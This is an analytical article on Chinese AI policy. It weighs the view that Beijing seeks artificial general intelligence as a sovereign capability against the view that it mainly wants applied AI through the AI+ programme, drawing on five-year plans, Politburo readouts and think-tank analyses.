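# Artificial general intelligence as a sovereign capability in China's state strategy

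## Terms, institutions and the history of technological self-reliance in China

The Chinese government treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national strategy. Its five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, ties AI to chips, data and software that China can supply for itself. Chinese leaders describe AI as a field of competition with other great powers, above all the United States. Analysts agree that AI is strategic for China, but they disagree about whether the state wants general AI, meaning machines as capable as people across most mental work, as a capability that it owns, or wants AI as a tool for its economy.

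The Jamestown Foundation argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that frontier research and wide use in the economy support each other, and that the research opens a path to general AI as "a sovereign capability". The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* emphasizes the economy and a plan that puts practical applications ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. Other analysts think Beijing wants control of the technology, whatever AI becomes. Much of the disagreement depends on terms that each camp uses differently.

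### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, such as a single system that could do the work of a lawyer, a chemist and an accountant. People disagree about the exact definition. An early 2025 essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, defined AGI as AI that surpasses people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains. The same essay quotes Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who set a lower bar of "more than 80% of human capabilities". Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in almost every field.

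Applied AI is AI built or adapted for a particular use, such as a camera system that finds faulty parts on an assembly line. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out a programme called AI+, which aims to spread this kind of AI through industry, science, public services and government. The line between applied and general AI blurs in practice, because a company can adapt one general-purpose model for a hospital, a bank and a tax office. Spending on such a model is therefore consistent with more than one theory of what Beijing wants.

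A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to the Jamestown Foundation, R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, was the first Chinese model that observers widely regarded as a credible frontier breakthrough. Frontier models from early 2025 are now far behind the current ones. R1 is also an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

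Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Examples include the data centres at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, one of eight national computing hubs.

A sovereign capability is one that a state can build, run and control without another state's permission, as China can with its nuclear arsenal. A modest factory-inspection system that runs on Chinese chips and software would qualify, but a first-rate Chinese model that depends on American chips would not, because Washington can stop further shipments. An AI system can therefore be sovereign or general without being both, so evidence that Beijing wants sovereign AI does not show whether it wants AGI.

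The dispute centres on the Chinese policy term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The term appears once in the most debated sentence of the plan's AI chapters, which EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, renders as a call for "exploring pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, published by the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), uses "AGI" but warns that the Chinese term need not carry the same connotations. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), prefers "general-purpose". Under the first translation, the Chinese state has told its researchers to look for a route to machines with human-level ability, while under the second it has asked for AI that can handle many kinds of task, which chatbots already do. The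 sentence does not define the term, so readers tend to interpret it according to the strategy they already expected.

### Who makes AI policy

China has two hierarchies, the Communist Party and the state, and the Party ranks higher. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, Matt Sheehan writes that real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines and Party committees inside state bodies. He calls parts of the guide informed speculation because outsiders can see little of the rivalry between offices, though the formal division of labour is clearer.

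| Body | Party or state | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo | Party | Top leaders under Xi Jinping; sets the political direction |
| State Council | State | Cabinet under Premier Li Qiang; issued the national AI plan of 2017 and AI+ |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Party | Sets science priorities; approves major projects and laboratories |
| National Development and Reform Commission | State | Planning ministry; leads AI+, with a large role in compute and data |
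| Ministry of Science and Technology | State, with a Party office inside it | Advises on the long-term course of science; funds major projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | State | Industrial uses, technical standards and testing |
| Ministry of Commerce | State | Export controls |
| Cyberspace Administration | Mixed | Writes and enforces most binding rules on algorithms and models |
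| Local governments | State | Subsidies, computing centres and pilot projects |

The State Council issues major development plans. The ministries and the Cyberspace Administration issue almost all regulations, with direction and approval from above. The Cyberspace Administration has unusually direct access to the top leadership because it doubles as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The planning ministry's role is less clear. Sheehan reports that the leadership asked it to coordinate AI policy across the government after the American chatbot ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind, but never announced the role. The best public evidence for it is that the ministry has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023.

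The Central Science and Technology Commission is even more secretive. The Party created it in 2023, made Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang its chair and placed its office in the science ministry. IGCC (2025), the University of California's institute on global conflict, counts the commission among the ways Xi has tightened command over science. Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China’s New Central Science and Technology Commission*, pieced together its work from scattered details that ministries and provinces had published. It seems to meet about once a quarter, and it approves laboratories, regional science centres and national "megaprojects", including one for deep-earth exploration. Goodrich found almost no public reference to the commission in connection with chips or AI, yet thought it was almost certainly active in both. If Beijing had a central AGI programme, the commission would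 probably be one of the places to house it, and the lack of public references is weak evidence for or against such a programme.

### How much authority each document carries

A speech by Xi has no legal force, but it carries great political weight because officials draft later documents from it. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China needed "autonomous and controllable" AI hardware and software that work together. Eleven months later, the five-year plan called for an "independent, controllable, and coordinated hardware–software ecosystem". aisafetychina noted that the plan's passage on safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response also closely follows Xi's remarks at the same Politburo session. The Politburo also repeats its policy signals. On 30 July 2026, it called for deeper implementation of AI+, as Jiemian News (界面新闻) reported in *中共中央政治局：深入实施“人工智能+”行动，发展智能经济新形态* (2026).

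Leaders' speeches are broad, and lower bodies have to work out what they require. Speeches are therefore good evidence of leaders' priorities but poor evidence of what they will fund. According to ChinaTalk, after the Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 at a 2023 meeting, the Party newspaper *People's Daily* explained the term and the industry ministry made it a funding topic.

A five-year plan covers the whole government. The Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approves it. The legislature turned this custom into statute when it adopted a planning law on 12 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). Li Hongzhong, a vice-chairman of the legislature's standing committee, presented the draft law a week earlier. He described the five-year plan as the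 guide for every other plan at every level, and said that superiors would consider its implementation when assessing regions and departments (李鸿忠, *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, 2026).

Some parts of a plan bind officials more than others. The 2026 plan makes particular regions and departments responsible for binding targets, in areas such as public services, the environment and security, but offers only a favourable policy environment for indicative targets in industrial development. The sentence on general AI has no figure, deadline or budget, so it would be hard to show that an official had failed to meet it.

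Ministries issue both departmental rules and notices, which differ in legal force. Departmental rules bind companies and citizens, and the law limits who may write them. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) lists the ministries and commissions, the central bank, the audit office and certain other agencies with regulatory powers. The Cyberspace Administration's rules on generative AI are departmental rules. A ministry notice is formally not law, though people treat such documents as law in practice, according to teaching slides from the University of Würzburg. "Opinions" have the same status. AI+ is an opinion, and its weight comes from the rank of the State Council, which issued it.

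Local plans carry authority only within their own territory, and provinces must now submit their development plans to the planning ministry, which checks them against the national plan. Several local governments adopted the language of general AI early. The city of Beijing issued measures on it in 2023, and Anhui province wrote a three-year action plan. The Jamestown Foundation treats these as trials of a national goal. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) notes, though, that earlier in the reform era localities could choose what to test, and the centre typically approved the results afterwards. A local plan from 2023 may therefore reflect a city's desire for investment more than the leadership's intentions. The wording supports Jamestown's interpretation a little, since the city's measures spoke of "exploring new paths" to general AI (通用人工智能) and the national plan used almost the same phrase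 three years later.

### From the bomb programme to the chip controls

Self-reliance, in the Party's usage, means making core technologies at home so that foreign suppliers cannot cut China off. Its founding story is "two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星), the weapons and space programme of the 1950s to 1970s. China began the programme with Soviet help, but Moscow refused to hand over a prototype atomic bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts the next year. Chinese scientists continued under tight central direction. They tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970.

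Party leaders still cite the bomb programme as proof that concentrated effort can overcome a foreign embargo, but it is an imperfect model for chipmaking. The bomb's only customer was the state, which cared little about cost, and a successful test was enough. A chip factory has to make millions of nearly flawless parts at a tolerable price, then repeat this with a better design a year or two later.

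In 2014 the government tried a more commercial method by setting up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the "Big Fund", which takes stakes in chip companies. The first round raised about 139 billion yuan (more than $20 billion at the time), and ChinaTalk puts the third at $47 billion. The fund came before the American measures that people often credit with starting China's drive for its own chips.

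Export controls forbid the transfer of a technology abroad or require a licence for it. The US Commerce Department used them in April 2018, when it barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years. It had found that ZTE broke a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and recovered only after Washington lifted the ban that July, in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. In May 2018, while the ban was in force, Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists that the country could not obtain core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them.

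The United States next restricted Huawei, a larger telecoms company. From May 2019, American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei could still design its own chips and have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make them, so in 2020 the United States extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment or software. TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei that September. Designing its own chips had not protected Huawei, because it relied on a foreign manufacturer whose equipment the United States could regulate.

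On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its restrictions from individual Chinese companies to China as a whole. New rules required licences to export to China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and equipment for making advanced chips. They also restricted the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees the effect in China's five-year plans. The plan for 2021–2025 treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation, whereas its successor is far more explicit about bottlenecks and control of critical technologies. The Big Fund was already eight years old in 2022, so the controls seem to have accelerated China's pursuit of self-reliance rather than started it.

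### The new whole-nation system and "independent and controllable"

The new whole-nation system (新型举国体制) is the Party's name for coordinating ministries, laboratories and companies to pursue national technology goals. Compared with the bomb programme, it is "new" mainly in the role it gives companies. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products at scale. The 2026 plan provides for open competitions for key projects, prizes, subsidies paid after results are delivered, and more freedom for lead companies to choose technical routes and distribute funds.

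Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, argues that the state uses purchasing rules and subsidies to make its preferred choice the cheapest one, rather than ordering firms to build specific models or adopt particular chips. This arrangement is looser than the word "system" suggests. It also makes a firm's motives hard to judge, because the firm would make the same choice whether it was pursuing profit or following the Party's wishes.

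AGI may not have a place in this machinery. The plan promises "unconventional measures" for a list of bottlenecks that includes integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. It covers AI in the next section, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, in milder language about frontier research. The strongest wording therefore applies to the chips that AI runs on but not to the models. ChinaTalk had reached a compatible view in early 2025, arguing that Xi had invoked the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite" in general terms without directing any such mobilisation at AGI.

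"Independent and controllable" (自主可控) is the official phrase for technology whose design and supply China controls. Huawei's phone chips in 2020 only partly qualified, because the company designed them but Washington could stop their supply. Chinese chip policy remains divided over how much foreign technology to tolerate in the meantime. Chinese documents on AI safety also use "controllable" to describe the machine's behaviour. The industry minister's statement in March 2026 that AI must "remain under the control of people" concerned human command over AI systems, which even a model built entirely from Chinese parts could lack.

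## The view that Beijing wants general AI as a national capability

Matthew Johnson made the fullest case for this view in his October 2025 brief for the Jamestown Foundation. He thinks the Party has worked towards general AI since 2017, at first without making it an explicit goal, and wants a version that China builds and the Party governs. He disagrees with the many commentators who took AI+, a programme the State Council had issued about five weeks before the brief, as a sign that Beijing cared mainly about applications.

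### The Jamestown argument

The argument begins with control, because a country that makes its own breakthroughs in general models does not have to rely on foreigners for the theory, software or chips. If such models lead to general intelligence, that country will have it without having to accept foreign conditions. Frontier research takes years to bring returns, but wide use of AI brings them sooner, because companies earn money from the models and the Party can take credit for growth and better services. Research then gives companies stronger models to sell. Johnson calls frontier research and wide use "two inseparable pillars" and concludes that Beijing does not have to choose between them.

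The link from AI use back to research is clearest at companies such as Alibaba, which train models and also sell access to them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool contributes much less directly to work on general AI, and the Jamestown Foundation brief does not trace the money. A bigger problem is that the argument fits almost any evidence. If it is right, Beijing will both fund frontier laboratories and push AI into factories, and only neglect of frontier research would clearly contradict it.

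Johnson's history is easier to check. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" as a research subject. In 2020, Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Provinces then held competitions for uses of general AI. One in Inner Mongolia in December 2023 drew more than 120 companies, and another in Anhui involved more than 300 teams, some of which could win subsidies worth millions of dollars. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025, Shanghai named five branches of general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

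Johnson found the same goal in national industrial policy. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan general and industry-specific large models together, and AI+ followed in August with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. He expected more prescriptive targets for compute, model capability and the use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. If the strategy works, China would narrow the gap with American companies and could export models that the Party has shaped.

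### Xi's two study sessions on AI

At a Politburo study session, an outside expert lectures the leadership and Xi gives a speech, which the state news agency Xinhua then summarises. Two of these sessions have dealt with AI.

Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured at the first, on 31 October 2018. In DigiChina's translation, *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi called AI "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. He asked for more research on fundamental theory and urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" ahead of the frontier. He also wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". But much of the speech was about using AI in industry, medicine, elder care, government services and policing, and Xi wanted development to be "guided by demand and driven by the market".

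The second session took place on 25 April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released R1. According to the readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told his colleagues to "face disparities head-on". He said China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to win superiority in AI, and had to master high-end chips and basic software to build an "autonomous and controllable" AI system. He also wanted AI to change how scientists work in every field. The 2018 readout does not mention chips. The American chip controls of 2022 came between the two speeches, and by 2025 Xi had moved from calling for core technology in general to naming specific bottlenecks.

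Xi's interest in basic theory is the best support in the speeches for the AGI view. A government that only wanted to install existing models in factories and hospitals would have little reason to ask for new theory. But better theory could also make ordinary models cheaper and more reliable, and neither readout mentions AGI. The headline of the 2025 readout tells officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications". The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), has "prioritize practical application". Johnson writes in the Jamestown Foundation brief that Xi gave equal weight to frontier breakthroughs and broad deployment. That fairly describes the body of the readout, but the brief leaves out the headline's instruction.

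### The scientists who argue for a national effort

Zhu Songchun has asked for much more than Xi has. He researched computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles, before moving to China in 2020 and founding BIGAI. According to *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), BIGAI was the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly made AGI its sole mission. CSET also found that it had recruited some 30 top scientists trained at leading American and British universities.

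In March 2023 Zhu submitted a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body to which he belongs. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, he asked the state to give AGI the same rank as "two bombs, one satellite". He compared AGI's influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology, and said that the first country to build a truly general agent would hold the "ace in the hole" of international competition. He wanted the national government to plan clusters of research, industry and investment funds under domestic control. ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, and Zhu feared that the American lead would grow.

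*The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025) summarises an interview in which Zhu said general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions from its own values. A chatbot that answers many kinds of question would not meet this definition. CSET's translator still chose "general purpose AI" for 通用人工智能 in the interview, because Chinese writers usually use the term in that weaker sense. Zhu's audience may therefore have had something more modest in mind, and an official could have supported his proposal without sharing his aim.

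Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, directs Pengcheng Laboratory, which is a partner of Huawei and is subject to American export restrictions. In a February 2025 *People's Daily* article, translated as *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, he called AI "a strategic high ground in great power competition". In the full Chinese text, republished by the technology site Laoyaoba, Gao describes the world as moving from weak AI, which handles particular tasks, to strong AI, a term that usually means machines with general, human-like intelligence. He expected strong AI to have its greatest effects in the more distant future, and wrote that whoever made the breakthrough first would control what came next.

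Gao's recommendations are broader than an AGI programme. He wanted the new whole-nation system to work on large models, computer vision and autonomous unmanned systems, and Chinese chips to replace foreign ones in a national computing network. He also recommended AI+, open-source software and links between AI and mobile networks. The article appeared in a series on Xi's political thought and repeats Xi's 2018 language about a strategic lever almost word for word, so it is weak evidence of a separate campaign by Gao. It does show that a scientist who had briefed the leadership could use the Party's main newspaper to present strong AI as a prize for nations.

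The two men also disagree about how to build general AI. Gao expects large models to remain the main route for the foreseeable future. Zhu calls it a misconception that general AI is simply big data, big compute and large models, and prefers "small data, big tasks", in which a system learns to do a lot from limited data. Unlike the bomb programme, a Chinese AGI programme would have no decisive test to settle such a dispute, so it would have to pick one research school or fund several at once. China seems to be funding several. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes a varied research portfolio pursuing a "state-sponsored goal" of general AI.

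### Embodied AI in Wuhan

Embodied AI learns by acting in a real or simulated environment, whereas a standard large model learns mostly from a fixed store of text and images. Zhu's best-known example is Tong Tong, a virtual child. In remarks transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he said his team first placed the agent in a small room with toys on a table, then gave it an apartment, a family and a kindergarten, and later a town full of people to deal with. The tasks became more abstract as the setting grew.

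*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes an attempt to apply this idea to a whole city. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". It would first bring AI into the city's industry, commerce and science. The local computing centre began with 100 petaflops and had 400 by September 2024, when it reportedly served 300 companies. In November 2022 researchers linked to Zhu and Peking University set up a second institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator".

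The simulator combines data on individuals, groups and public services in a virtual society of millions of people. Officials could use it to test policies before adopting them, monitor crowd movements or get early warning of trouble. The developers give the AI values that suit the Party and expect it to learn by interacting with this environment. It would gain more experience as its services spread, and the developers hope that general intelligence will emerge from this cycle. Johnson's two pillars would then merge, because using the system would also improve it.

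Most of this account rests on statements by the developers, local officials and Chinese media about what the simulator is meant to do. The study reports no measurements showing that the simulator brings AI closer to AGI. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the project to other cities if it succeeds, partly because earlier national programmes also started with trials in Wuhan. Their evidence from the central government is more direct. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main research funder, asked for simulations of this kind in its guide for AGI research. It also asked for "humanlike cognitive learning frameworks", which suggests an interest in more than versatile chatbots.

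The study's broadest finding is that AGI is a goal of Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. The evidence for companies is plentiful. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and the head of the start-up Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, according to ChinaTalk. Baidu's chief executive was more doubtful, saying the most powerful AI was still far from AGI. The institutes in Beijing and Wuhan state the goal openly.

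The claim about the national government has thinner support. Hannas and colleagues cite DeepSeek's description of itself and earlier CSET work on Chinese research. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* concluded from scientific papers that China was moving toward broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy", and that scholars were working under a mandate to gain a first-mover advantage. Research papers are good evidence of what scientists work on and, in a state-funded system, of what the state will fund, but they are much poorer evidence of how highly the leadership ranks AGI among its aims.

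### Why a state would want it

People who hold this view, and the Chinese scientists they quote, give several reasons for wanting general AI. A state could act on most of these reasons without wanting general AI.

First-mover advantage is the reason that depends most on AGI. *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), a report on the April session in the state newspaper *China Daily*, ran under a line about a nation striving for "first-mover advantage". If the first country to reach AGI could use it to speed up its own research and stay ahead, second place would be worth little, but the case for a national race would be much weaker if rivals could copy the breakthrough within a year. Gao's article does not explain why a lead would last. ChinaTalk noted that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Party's science commission, has also said that China will not "blindly follow trends or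 engage in unrestrained international competition".

In both speeches, Xi shows a fear of dependence that applies to a factory's inspection software as much as to AGI. According to ChinaTalk, Liu Qingfeng, the president of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, argued in 2023 that Chinese models could develop independently only if developers built them on domestic platforms. Zhu extends the worry to ideas. He told Yuan that the American portrayal of data, compute and chips as barriers other countries cannot overcome discourages investors elsewhere and draws capital to the United States. He therefore wants China to have its own theory of general AI as well as its own chips.

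The military argument for AGI comes mostly from people outside the leadership. Zhu's 2023 proposal listed the military and "cognitive confrontation", a contest over what people believe, among the fields that AGI would disrupt. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*, reported an academic's warning that China could lose enough power to shift leverage across the Taiwan Strait. Neither Politburo readout mentions military uses. Leaders may prefer not to discuss them in public, but in that case a military motive could only be inferred.

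Gao wrote that the leader in AI would have more say in international affairs. In July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his presence as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. The measures in his speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), included 5,000 training places for developing countries and AI weather warnings for 30 of them. China can win influence in these ways with the technology it already has.

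Economic growth is the most common official reason. In 2024 Zhu called AGI typical of "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth through advanced technology, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2024). Alibaba's Eddie Wu, quoted by ChinaTalk, argues more specifically that wages make up half of world output, so machines that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Wu's argument depends on AGI or something close to it, whereas the growth that Xi described in 2018 and 2025 requires only good automation across many industries.

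### From frontier AI to AGI

Beijing clearly wants frontier AI. Concluding that it wants AGI also requires assuming that Chinese leaders expect frontier research to lead to AGI and would welcome it. A government could want the best available models each year because they write better software or find more drug candidates, without having a settled opinion about where the research will end.

Johnson fills this gap largely by interpretation. In his Jamestown Foundation brief, he concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018 but argues that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". He treats the April 2025 session as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. The industry ministry's instruction of June 2025 concerned 通用大模型 (general large models), which already exist. The phrases Johnson quotes from AI+ refer to agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy", and none contains 通用人工智能 (AGI). He nevertheless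 concludes that the State Council had "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark of modernisation.

He argues that later leaders meant general AI, among other things, when they spoke of "new-generation AI", because the 2017 plan had included general AI under that label. But leaders can use a broad label without referring to everything it covers. If a government's energy plan includes research on nuclear fusion, its next speech about energy is not necessarily about fusion. The brief is also inconsistent, since it quotes the words 通用人工智能 ("general AI") from the 2017 plan, then states that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term.

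Companies' ambitions are also weak evidence for this view. Eddie Wu has said that AGI is certain and that superintelligence is the ultimate goal, and Johnson cites this as a sign that the "Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. But Wu runs a company that needs investors and customers. Zhu himself said in the remarks that Geopolitechs transcribed that most people in companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money.

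More recent evidence is mixed. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) described Chinese officials in September 2026 as "laser-focused" on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. In his July speech, Xi called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity", and none of the four principles he set out concerned general intelligence. But he was addressing a diplomatic audience and was unlikely to announce a race there. State media have also published cautious views. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should come first. The newspaper noted that the views were not necessarily its own, and the same caveat applies to the essays in *People's Daily* that favour a race.

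The best official evidence for the AGI view is the Politburo's call in spring 2023 to develop 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it, which Johnson does not use. ChinaTalk identifies this as the top leadership's first use of the term. The five-year plan used it again, five months after the Jamestown brief appeared. These texts make general AI an explicit national interest, however one translates the term. The 2023 explanation in *People's Daily* covered any AI that can do many tasks. A 2025 commentary on the state-run news site Huanqiu defined it more ambitiously, as systems that learn efficiently, generalise, and set and complete their own tasks in complex, changing environments, which is close to Zhu's definition. This is only one commentator's definition, but it suggests that the stronger meaning has spread beyond the laboratories that specialise in AGI.

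## The view that Beijing wants AI mainly for its applications

Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, stated this view plainly to a US House committee in April 2026. "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI," he testified. In his account, they want a general-purpose technology that will speed up manufacturing, medicine, research and public services.

People who hold this view accept that some Chinese laboratories are working on AGI, but they judge the state's priorities by where it puts its effort. China has limited money, chips, skilled people and official attention, and its largest campaign to direct them is AI+, which promotes applications. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, grants that the public emphasis on applications could hide a secret AGI programme, but he thinks a government whose largest campaign promotes applications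 probably cares about them most.

### What AI+ covers

Beijing first announced AI+ in the 2024 government work report, an annual statement of priorities. According to Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, officials gave no full account of it until August 2025, when the State Council published its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The name copies Internet+, a 2015 campaign to move traditional businesses online, and the plus sign is followed by the name of a sector, as in "AI + manufacturing". The State Council chose six fields for the initiative.

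| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for scientific research, shared datasets, faster movement from laboratory to product |
| Industry | AI in factory design, testing and production; crop breeding and farm drones; agents in finance, law and logistics |
| Consumption | Connected cars, AI phones, home devices, wearables and robots |
| Livelihoods | Virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, elder care, job training |
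| Governance | City management, government paperwork, disaster warning, policing, pollution monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a central role for the United Nations |

The State Council wants the six fields to make broad and deep use of AI by 2027, and the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by the same year. It wants that rate to exceed 90% by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. The goal for 2035, which has no percentage, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society. That year is also the Party's existing deadline for basic "socialist modernization".

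The percentages therefore concern the spread of certain products. Smart terminals include cars, phones, computers and robots with AI built in, and the Chinese original adds 等应用 ("and other such applications"), which makes the category wider still. The State Council did not say what the 70% is a share of, which could be people, companies or devices. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the figure covered the six fields or the whole economy, and got different answers. He regards the targets as gestures that nobody can measure. A country where nine in ten people owned an AI phone could still have many factories and offices that barely used AI, though journalists, including VandeHei, often describe the 2030 figure as a plan to put AI into 90% of the economy.

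The latest official figure has a similar problem. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported on 1 December that AI's "overall penetration rate" in key industries had passed 80%, according to the planning ministry. That is above China's 2027 target, but the two aren't comparable because the target is for devices and agents and the new figure is for industries. Xinhua did not explain how the ministry calculated it. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports a more concrete claim from the ministry, that China has built over 10,000 advanced smart factories, which use AI for jobs such as quality inspection and fault diagnosis.

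### How officials carry it out

The State Council attached no budget or penalties to AI+. Sheehan describes the method as "call-and-response", in which the leadership announces a priority and ministries, mayors, universities and companies respond with their own projects. Officials who respond can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. After the national AI plan of 2017, one branch of Beijing's police spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. Many such projects waste money, but Sheehan thinks the campaigns can still be worthwhile if the technology is useful in enough places.

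According to Sheehan, the planning ministry wrote the AI+ document and coordinates the work. Other ministries have since turned it into plans for their own sectors. The energy plan, which CSET translated, calls for at least five specialised large models in industries such as power grids and electricity generation. The education ministry published its *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) reported that the industry ministry published a software plan in October 2026. That plan sets targets for 2028 that an inspector could check, unlike the national percentages: AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies, and 100 flagship agents.

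Local governments compete to respond. In December 2025 Chongqing's city government promised to pass 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national deadline, and 80% by 2027. Its plan for 2026–2030 repeats the national target of 90% and adds a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the intelligent economy. Chongqing's officials have a reason to promise more than Beijing asked for, so these figures are better evidence of how Beijing's priorities reach local governments than of how much AI the city will use. The central government also supports more than 30 pilot bases, where companies can test AI before they buy it. One in Jinan, for industrial software, plans to try out 20 model uses.

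Funding may be the weak point of AI+. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, points out that Internet+ spread technologies that already worked, such as mobile payments, when investors were eager. A hospital needs months or years to fit AI to its procedures, and Chinese venture capital had shrunk badly by 2025. Local governments, which used to earn large sums from selling land, also have less to spend. For these reasons, Sheehan leans towards thinking that AI+ will disappoint. That would be a failure of execution, and would not show that Beijing had wanted something other than applications.

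### An ageing country with strong factories

Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, explains AI+ through demography. China's population peaked at about 1.41 billion in 2021 and may shrink by 100 to 200 million by 2050. About 22% of Chinese people were over 60 in 2025, and forecasters expect that share to reach 32.5% by 2035. The leadership still wants the economy to grow by at least 4.5% a year on average until 2035. Cheap labour and a housing boom drove earlier growth, but China can no longer rely on either.

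The remaining route is to raise total factor productivity, which measures how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. A factory raises it by making more goods with the same workers, machines and hours, but not by doubling its workers and machines to double its output. The planning ministry presented AI+ as a way to raise this kind of productivity. Trivium China concludes that Beijing's real race is against "the ticking clock of China's demographic and economic challenges", and notes that the AI+ document does not mention AGI.

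Weak demand at home is a second motive. Chinese households spend less than policymakers want, especially on services, and the property crisis has made them more cautious. The State Council hopes that new AI devices and services will give them reasons to buy. On the supply side, China's manufacturing base gives it an advantage in anything that combines AI with hardware. According to VandeHei, more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 were in China.

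However, an ageing country also has good reason to want AGI, because a machine that could do most human work would relieve a labour shortage far better than an inspection camera. Such a country would put applications first only if its leaders thought AGI was distant or uncertain. There is some evidence that Chinese elites did think so. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) cites a report that most delegates at the 2024 session of the legislature and its advisory body saw AGI as far off and detached from China's economic reality. But at the previous year's session, Zhu Songchun had proposed a national AGI effort.

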